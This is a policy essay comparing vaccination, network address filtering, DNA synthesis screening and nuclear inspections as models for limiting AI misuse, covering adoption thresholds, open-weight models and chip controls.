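Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took more than promises. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check members' records, install cameras and seals, and take samples. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so they have a physical quantity to look for. Many governments also had less need of a bomb because an ally's arsenal protected them.

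Nuclear inspections have had serious failures. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Member states then gave inspectors wider powers. In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that plutonium samples did not match the government's account, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006. Detecting a violation helps only if other countries are willing and able to act on it.

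### Four features compared

The four safeguards differ in whether an attacker can choose the weakest provider, whom adoption protects, whether anyone can control a scarce input, and how much harm one failure causes.

| | Can an attacker choose the weakest provider? | Whom does adoption protect? | Is there a scarce input to control? | Harm from one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccination | There is no attacker | The adopter and others | None needed | Usually a local outbreak |
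| Address filtering | Yes | Mostly others | No | Usually hours of disruption |
| DNA screening | Yes, if it is clear who screens | Mostly others | Partly, since few companies make gene-length DNA | Possibly a pandemic |
| Nuclear treaty | Rarely, since few countries can supply the material | The adopter, if rivals also comply | Yes, uranium and plutonium | A destroyed city or a nuclear war |

Majority adoption works best for vaccination, where people have a personal reason to adopt the safeguard and no attacker seeks out the gaps. Filtering has neither advantage, and 75 per cent adoption has not stopped the attacks. These attacks are tolerable because most victims recover quickly. The nuclear treaty covers a far more destructive technology, and it has worked as well as it has largely because governments can control the material.

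Aligning AI resembles vaccination when the danger is an accident. A hospital that uses a well-aligned assistant protects its own patients first, so it has good reason to choose one. The threshold formula could also apply to a malicious program that copies itself between computers. If each infected computer would infect five others, repairing 80 per cent of computers at random would stop the spread. But an attacker can rewrite the program to use a different flaw. While a vaccinated person cannot easily pass on measles, one company's aligned model does nothing to stop another company's model from helping an extortionist.

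Deliberate misuse of AI is more like address forgery, because an extortionist who attacks a hospital needs only one capable model that will help, and the hospital suffers the damage instead of the model's developer. If developers respond as network operators have, adoption of safeguards could stop well short of 100 per cent and stay there for years, even if the safeguards cost little. AI misuse is also harder to stop, because nobody can disconnect a downloaded model the way operators can disconnect a network that keeps sending forged packets, and a single failure could do far more harm.

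DNA screening suggests how a large majority of AI companies could discourage misuse. Someone who asks one AI service after another for help with a weapon risks being reported to the police each time, just as a buyer does with DNA suppliers. This deterrence does not work for open-weight models, because people can try them in private until one helps. IFP's argument that 80 per cent can be enough therefore applies much better to AI services than to open-weight models.

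The advanced chips that developers need to train leading models are partly comparable to nuclear material. Few organisations have enough of them, and governments could inspect large data centres as they inspect enrichment plants. But unlike plutonium, a model can be copied, so a developer can give it away and still keep it. Controls on chips can therefore limit who trains the most capable models, but they do much less to limit who uses a model after its release. Inspectors would also find it harder to recognise a violation, because the same chips can train a medical assistant or a tool for attacking hospitals.

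Some protection against biological attacks can come from outside AI, since a DNA supplier can refuse an order regardless of which model gave the advice. The timing of the new rules therefore matters. The American policy takes full effect in October 2027. If open models continue to trail closed ones by about half a year, anyone will by then be able to download a model about as capable as the best closed models of spring 2027.
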